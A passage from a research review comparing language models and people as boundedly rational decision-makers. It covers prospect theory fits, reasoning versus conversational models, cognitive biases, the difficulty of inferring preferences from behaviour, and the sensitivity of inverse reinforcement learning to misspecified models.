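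The effect of assigned roles is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to act as, for example, a mathematician or an elderly person did not change its consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced consistency.

These tests may also be too easy to reveal a limit on computation. Andrews points out that the 2023 experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev report that in an experiment with three goods and 50 choices, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870. If computation limits a language model, its score should fall as goods and choices are added, even if the wording stays the same.

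### Prospect theory

Consistency tests don't show what kind of mistake an agent makes. For choices between gambles, the most widely used description of human mistakes is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It replaces amounts of money with a value function *v* and probabilities with decision weights *w*. In a common version,

*v*(*x*) = *x*^σ for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −λ × (−*x*)^σ for losses

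*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

People count gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. If σ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which psychologists call loss aversion. If γ is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. At γ = 0.6, for example, a 10% chance counts as 19% and a 90% chance as 70%. When all three parameters are 1, the agent maximizes its expected payoff.

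The theory explains why people may choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this framing effect with one of Kahneman and Tversky's questions. In the first version, people imagine receiving $1,000, then choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000, and most take the sure gain. In the second, they imagine receiving $2,000, then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and most take the gamble. In both versions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and having an equal chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000.

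Suppose σ is 0.5 and probabilities are not distorted. The sure gain is worth √500, or 22.4, and the gamble is worth half of √1,000, or 15.8, so the sure gain is better. For losses, the values are −22.4 and −15.8, so the gamble is better.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles:

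| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The researchers also presented each pair as losses. They varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation, and put each question to each model ten times. They presented every gamble in two ways, by stating its probabilities or by listing 20 or 100 past payoffs. People choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience instead of a description. Ge and colleagues call the corresponding difference in the models' choices the description–history gap.

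The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, chose much as an agent would if it always took the higher expected payoff. The correlations with that agent's choices ranged from 0.86 to 1 for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places or when gains became losses.

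Finding the better option takes two multiplications, so intractability can't explain these errors. The errors also differed from people's. Leading models' choices had a correlation of at most 0.42 with people's, and the conversational models were more sensitive than people to both order and framing.

Every leading model acted less like a payoff maximizer when given lists of past payoffs, but the change was much larger for conversational models. This is consistent with a limit on computation, because averaging a list takes more arithmetic than multiplying two numbers. However, many models came closer to maximizing the expected payoff with 100 past payoffs than with 20, even though the longer list takes more work to average. The longer list also shows the odds more accurately, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra arithmetic.

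Most models chose better when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often led to worse choices than asking for one sentence. If only the amount of computation mattered, the mathematical explanation should have helped most. But the prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model may have chosen first and explained too late for the explanation to help it calculate. Ge and colleagues did not separately test asking for the choice first and asking for the explanation first.

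They also fitted prospect theory to the choices, combined with softmax choice. Their main version drops λ and gives each agent one precision for gains and another for losses, with limits of 0.01 and 1,000. For gambles with stated probabilities, the estimates included these:

| | σ | γ | Precision for gains | Precision for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
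| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.1 and people have almost the same σ and γ, so in this version they differ only in how consistently they choose. In the standard version, which has λ and a single precision, the estimates of σ and γ for people change to 0.04 and 0.13, which implies that people severely distort both money and probabilities. Three pairs of gambles are too few to settle which description is right. For example, GPT-5.1's values of 0.87 and 0.81 give the same ranking of options in all three pairs as expected payoff does.

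Among the open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version of the same size trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model when the probabilities were stated. Olmo-3-7B showed the same split. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore solve these problems, depending on its training. But this training also teaches a model to write out its calculations, so the comparison doesn't show whether better habits or more computation made the difference.

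### What longer reasoning corrects

More reasoning helps most when a task involves calculation. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions for expected utility. Models that reasoned before answering met these conditions more often than models that did not. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from choosing a sure amount to choosing a gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected payoff exceeded the sure amount. It showed almost no distortion of probabilities and little loss aversion.

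Even with reasoning, the model strongly preferred betting on a known 50% chance to betting on an unknown chance with the same expected payoff. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but no calculation of payoffs requires it. Prompting the model to feel mild fear stopped it from gambling at all. In the example Tak and colleagues give, the model works out that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to act afraid.

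Bini and colleagues found a similar divide in an older generation of models. They asked the models 16 questions from psychology experiments, ten about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, and six about preferences, such as the one about sure gains and losses. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the preference questions, the stronger models gave more of the irrational answers that people typically give: Claude 3 Opus gave four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three, and the older Claude 2 one. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings is partly responsible.

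Longer reasoning may not help at all in questions of judgment. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant addition. One of the biases was anchoring, in which an estimate moves towards a number mentioned beforehand. An anchoring item from the same collection adds a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget. The bias score is the average shift in the answer as a fraction of the scale, and is positive if the shift is in the usual human direction.

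Across four model families, reasoning models' answers shifted more than those of their non-reasoning counterparts by an average of 0.031 of the scale, a difference that chance could explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the cleanest comparison because the same network can answer with or without reasoning. Its average bias was no smaller when it wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning than when it wrote none. Longer reasoning might still help, but Kraishan's limits on reasoning length did not produce it. Haiku stopped well short of the highest limits, GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit.

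Anchoring moved answers in the same direction as people's in all seven models, by an average of 0.163, or about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced this by only 0.015, too little to rule out chance. Framing shifted answers in the opposite direction from people's, by 0.336. Loss aversion was also reversed on average, by 0.586, but results varied widely across items, and Kraishan notes that an agent maximizing expected payoff might produce the same result. The loss aversion score may therefore partly reflect good decisions. Each bias was tested with only five scenarios, so even the clearer results rest on little evidence.

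Models that reason can also make errors on problems that take almost no computation. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues, who asked models for the probabilities of logically related events. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Models violated such rules substantially even when they reasoned at length.

### Where the habits come from

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied which stage of training produces biases in two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers first train such models on large amounts of text (pretraining), then on examples of instructions and good answers (instruction tuning). The researchers tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination, then measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

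Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data did not cause the biases. On a measure of how well the models separate into groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both groupings are weak, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

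The experiment shows that biases mostly survive a change of instruction data. It doesn't prove that they come from the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Later training could also play a larger role in models that receive much more of it. The reversed framing effect that Kraishan found is hard to explain as an imitation of human text. Kraishan suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have overcorrected them.

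### Computing limits or learned habits

Together, the experiments favour learned habits as the explanation for the *direction* of these errors. Most of the problems are tiny, and changes in order or format that leave the choice the same can alter the answer. *STEER-ME* (2025) gives an example from elementary economics, in which a model had to find the total demand for a product by multiplying one consumer's demand by the number of consumers. Models often skipped this step when the possible answers weren't listed but did it correctly when they were, so they were evidently able to do the multiplication.

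Computation still seems to affect how often errors occur. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers with a single letter may be unable to compare two gambles reliably, even though the comparison is trivial for a computer. It would then have to choose in some other way, and training may have taught it to favour the first option or the safer-sounding one. On this view, reasoning removes an error when the missing step is a calculation, as with the gambles, but not when there is nothing to calculate, as with the anchors. None of the experiments tests this account directly, which would require varying the size of the problem and the amount of reasoning separately while keeping the wording fixed.

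Bini and colleagues used published questions, which models may have seen in training along with the usual human answer and the textbook correction. If a model repeated either one, its answer could be mistaken for a preference. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in their gambles to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognize the type of question.

The models in these experiments also date from 2025 or earlier, including those in Kraishan's study of October 2026. Similar habits occur in newer models, such as Gemma 4, which often picked whichever action came first in matching pennies. But the strength of these habits may change with every release. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a review of research on AI agents that shop for people, cites evidence that updating a model can substantially change which products its agents buy. It also reports that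 language models are more susceptible to nudges than people are.

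## Telling the models apart from behaviour

When an agent seems to make a poor choice, an observer can explain it by a small computing budget, a noisy choice rule or a habit from training. The observer may also be wrong about what the agent wants, in which case the choice may not have been a mistake.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model an agent as a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner *p*, which turns R into a policy *π*, so that *p*(R) = *π*. The observer wants to recover R and *p* from *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observation can't help.

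Suppose a delivery robot always takes the shorter of two roads. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for the shorter road | Reward for the longer road |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the shorter road whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one robot maximizes a reward and another minimizes the negative of that reward. The two always act alike. If the first takes short roads because its reward function favours them, the second takes them too, even though its reward function penalizes them. In general, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward it is given.

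The difference matters for helping the robot, because it would benefit from a new shortcut under the first model and from a detour under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can find the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra program of length *c*:

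K(*π*) ≤ K(*p*, R) + *c*.

Conversely, a planner that ignores rewards and follows *π* is little more than a copy of *π*:

K(ignoring planner, zero reward) ≤ K(*π*) + *c*.

So no explanation can be more than 2*c* shorter than the one in which the agent wants nothing. The explanation with the opposite reward is also about as short as the true one, because it adds only two minus signs.

The true explanation is probably longer than these. It must specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A description of what people do doesn't need to separate their biases from their tastes. There is an argument that the true explanation is longer, but no proof. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation has a one-letter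 name. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

An experimenter who tells an agent to earn points and then treats points as its utility makes an assumption of this kind. Changing the payoffs can help detect a planner that ignores payoffs, but not an agent that dislikes points and always fails to avoid them, because that agent responds to every change just as a points maximizer would.

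Alternatively, the observer can assume a choice rule and infer the reward, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under such an assumption, watching an agent in sufficiently different environments yields a reward function that also works in new ones. But a good fit doesn't confirm the rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a softmax-like model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability, although the inferred reward may not be the agent's own.

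Looking inside the agent can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose. A program for the first case estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. A program for the second estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 0.5. We can tell the two programs apart by reading their code if the variables mean what their names suggest, but a trained neural network has no such names.

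An AI agent's beliefs are another unknown, because behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions this partial evidence leaves possible when the environment changes.

### Inferring a hidden computing budget

Once an observer has assumed what type of planner an agent is, they can estimate the agent's computing budget from its choices. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) do this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* for agents that use anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step with a usable answer.

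Under softmax choice, an action's probability depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to find. Suppose an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue one when new side passages make the orange one harder to find. If the best route to each star is as long as before, softmax choice can't explain the switch, but a model of limited search can.

In their model, the agent draws a budget *b*, a number of search steps, for each decision. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is

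P(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(*b*) × P(*a* | *s*, R, *b*),

where the sum is over the possible budgets. The observer looks for the reward function and the budget probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely. Trying every budget might seem slow, but a search of 20 steps passes through the results of all shorter searches, so one run is enough.

For example, suppose a robot at a junction turns left 90% of the time when it looks 2 steps ahead and 10% when it looks 10 steps ahead. If it turns left on 80% of its visits, the best estimate is that it looks 2 steps ahead on 87.5% of them, because 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8.

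Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in mazes, on people playing a colour game, and on human chess games. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other will interpret the words. The models had to predict the next move in the mazes and in chess, and the intended colour in the colour game:

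| Task | Accuracy with inferred budget | Accuracy of rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess, games grouped by time limit | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The competing model used softmax choice in the first two tasks. In chess, it used the same kind of search but varied how much players relied on their first impression of a move.

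In the mazes, the method almost perfectly recovered the search depths of five agents, which ranged from 1 to 20 steps, while fitting the softmax model showed no significant difference between them. But the researchers had created these agents with the same search procedure that they then fitted, so the test was unusually favourable to the method. On human data, the models are nearly equal in accuracy.

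The estimated budgets are more informative. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. In the colour game, speakers appeared to reason about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest players didn't appear to do so at all. A real limit on computation should vary like this, though people who play slower chess may also differ in other ways.

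The estimates also depend on assuming the right kind of limit. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers memory limits instead, and an agent that forgets what it has found might look like one that searched too little.

### Changing time, size and wording

An experimenter can test a model more directly by keeping the goal fixed and changing how long the agent may think, how hard the problem is or how the problem is worded.

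Less time leads to worse decisions in chess, where the goal is clear. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that time pressure substantially harms even elite players' performance, and *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) finds that time pressure causes fewer deviations from a chess engine's choices in stronger players than in weaker ones. Players also appear to ration their time, since *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* links the time they spend on a move to how much thinking is likely to help.

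Time pressure can also push errors in one direction. In an experiment on lying in *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017), people had to search a series of payoffs for the highest. Under time pressure they decided in 13.8 seconds on average instead of 24.4. They were about as honest as before, but many settled for an early payoff that was better than its neighbours instead of continuing to the highest. A search that stops early explains this better than random noise does.

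Time limits are hard to enforce. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) notes that people can start thinking while they read the instructions, and that those who miss the deadline may differ from those who meet it. AI experiments have a similar problem. In *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how language models divide a computing budget among several problems, each computing command uses one unit of the budget, but planning in the model's own messages uses none.

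The largest data set on the effect of difficulty comes from people. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. They scored models on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a model with one step of reasoning, noisy choice and risk aversion scored 82%. Letting the noise and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game raised the score to 97%.

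Most of the improvement came from letting the noise vary. People chose less precisely in games that were harder to analyse, for example because finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, so a person's precision depends on the game. They also took longer over these games and, in a second experiment with 500 new games, felt less sure of their answers.

The table shows what each model predicts if the goal and the best choice stay the same. "Evidence" means that researchers have observed the predicted pattern, and "theory" means that the prediction follows from the model alone.

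| Model | More time to think | Harder or larger problem | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking costs | Fewer errors, as long as thinking is worthwhile (evidence: people) | Longer thinking, but more errors (evidence: people) | No change (theory) |
| Information prices | Choices move from the default towards the best action, if time makes information cheaper (theory) | More errors if more information is needed, but not if only more calculation is (theory) | Change only if the default changes (theory) |
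| Noisy play with fixed precision | No change (theory) | No change if the differences in utility stay the same (theory, contradicted in people) | No change (theory, contradicted in language models) |
| Shallow reasoning | A jump to the next level's choice, if time limits the depth (theory) | Correct up to some depth, then a lower level's choice (evidence: a language model) | Change only if the assumed behaviour of level-0 players changes (theory) |
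| Limited programs | Fewer errors only if time is the limit, not memory (theory) | Errors start when the problem outgrows the program (theory) | Change only if it supplies something the program lacks, such as a count of rounds (theory) |
| Learned habits | No change if there is nothing to calculate (evidence: language models) | Errors appear even in tiny problems (evidence: language models) | Choices change (evidence: language models) |

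The evidence on shallow reasoning comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the level-k games described earlier. The evidence for thinking costs comes from people, and the evidence for habits comes from language models in the previous section's experiments, so it doesn't show which model of decision-making better describes either group. Finding out would require making all three changes with the same agents.

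Some models also predict the same behaviour. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats habit as the limit of the information-price model, in which an agent with no capacity for information follows its default. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that an agent plans less as experience makes its habits more accurate. An agent that doesn't use extra time may therefore have a rigid habit, or an accurate one that isn't worth checking.

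### What a wrong model costs

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which mistakes about the choice rule still lead to an acceptable reward function. An observer who assumes perfect rationality is not guaranteed to infer an acceptable one if the agent deviates from it in any way.

Softmax choice is a safer assumption. An observer who makes it still learns which policies are best, as long as the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. This holds even if the observer assumes the wrong precision. If an agent picks A over B 88% of the time, the observer infers that A is worth 2 more than B when assuming a precision of 1, or 1 more when assuming a precision of 2, but A is better either way. The guarantee fails if the agent usually takes a worse action, as it might with a systematic bias.

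Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can be serious. Suppose a robot doesn't care whether it passes through a depot, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The robot's behaviour also fits a reward function that gives a reward of 900 for entering the depot and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If the robot's true discount factor is 0.91, the same reward and penalty add up to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, so an assistant that relied on them would steer the robot away from the depot. Making both 100 times as large raises this false loss to 1,000, and the reward function still fits the behaviour equally well under the assumed discount factor.

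Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse an inferred preference. For example, a softmax agent with precision 1 that values A at 0.001 more than B picks A 50.025% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time.

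These are worst cases, and an observer could reject the depot payments as implausible, but ordinary biases can also lead to wrong inferences. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with biases such as optimism and short-sightedness, then inferred their rewards. Assuming softmax choice could give worse results than making no inference. For example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it can't see a large one further away, and the observer wrongly concludes that the two are worth about the same.

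The same bias can help an observer infer an agent's reward function if the observer models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a car that planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so watching it removed only 0.004 of the observer's 1.39 nats of uncertainty about the reward function. Watching a car that planned 3 steps ahead removed 0.70 nats, because that car sometimes left the road to overtake if it valued speed enough.

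### When small errors grow

Which model is right also matters if an agent can rewrite its own program. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that this ability is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect in one of four ways.

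The agent earns between 0 and 1 per step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so its future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). The table shows upper limits on how much future value it can lose, measured at step *t*. The examples use γ = 0.95, which makes the maximum 20, and an error ε of 0.01:

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | At step 1 | At step 101 | At step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions up to ε worse than the best | The smaller of ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 | 1.69 | 20 |
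| Has a utility function that is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Has probabilities that are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Discounts the future too heavily | Depends on both discount factors | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Only the first limit grows, and it grows exponentially. A loss of 1.69 at step 101 counts as just 0.01 at step 1, because discounting multiplies it by 0.95¹⁰⁰. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore switch to a program that will cause this loss. The other three agents always choose the option they judge best, so they never switch to a program they consider worse.

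An agent that chooses imperfectly may at first behave just like one with a slightly wrong utility function. An observer who mistakes the first for the second would wrongly expect its losses to stay small.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every such agent would deteriorate this way. Their model lets the agent rewrite itself at any time, with nobody to correct it. If its designers truly care less about the future, the loss measured from the first step is at most ε. The danger arises if they added discounting only to make planning easier.

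### Whether a rough model is enough

One reply to these results is that many predictions don't need the right model. The three explanations of the delivery robot's behaviour attribute different goals to it but predict that it will take the same road, so a traffic planner can use any of them. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a simple model with the same noise in every game still scored 82%.

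Even for inferring goals, a rough model may be enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, confirm that a small, deliberately constructed bias can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But they also prove that under a further condition the expected squared error is at most

(2/*c*) × the average divergence of the agent's behaviour from the model.

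Here *c* measures how sharply the data favour one reward function over others. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Many but not all common biases meet this condition. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who identified the type of bias but misjudged its strength often did much better than one who assumed softmax choice.

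A rough model is riskier when a condition it leaves out changes. In the bluffing game described earlier, assuming a fixed rate of bluffing worked as well as quantal response equilibrium, but it would have failed badly for GPT-4o-mini once the researchers reworded the rules.
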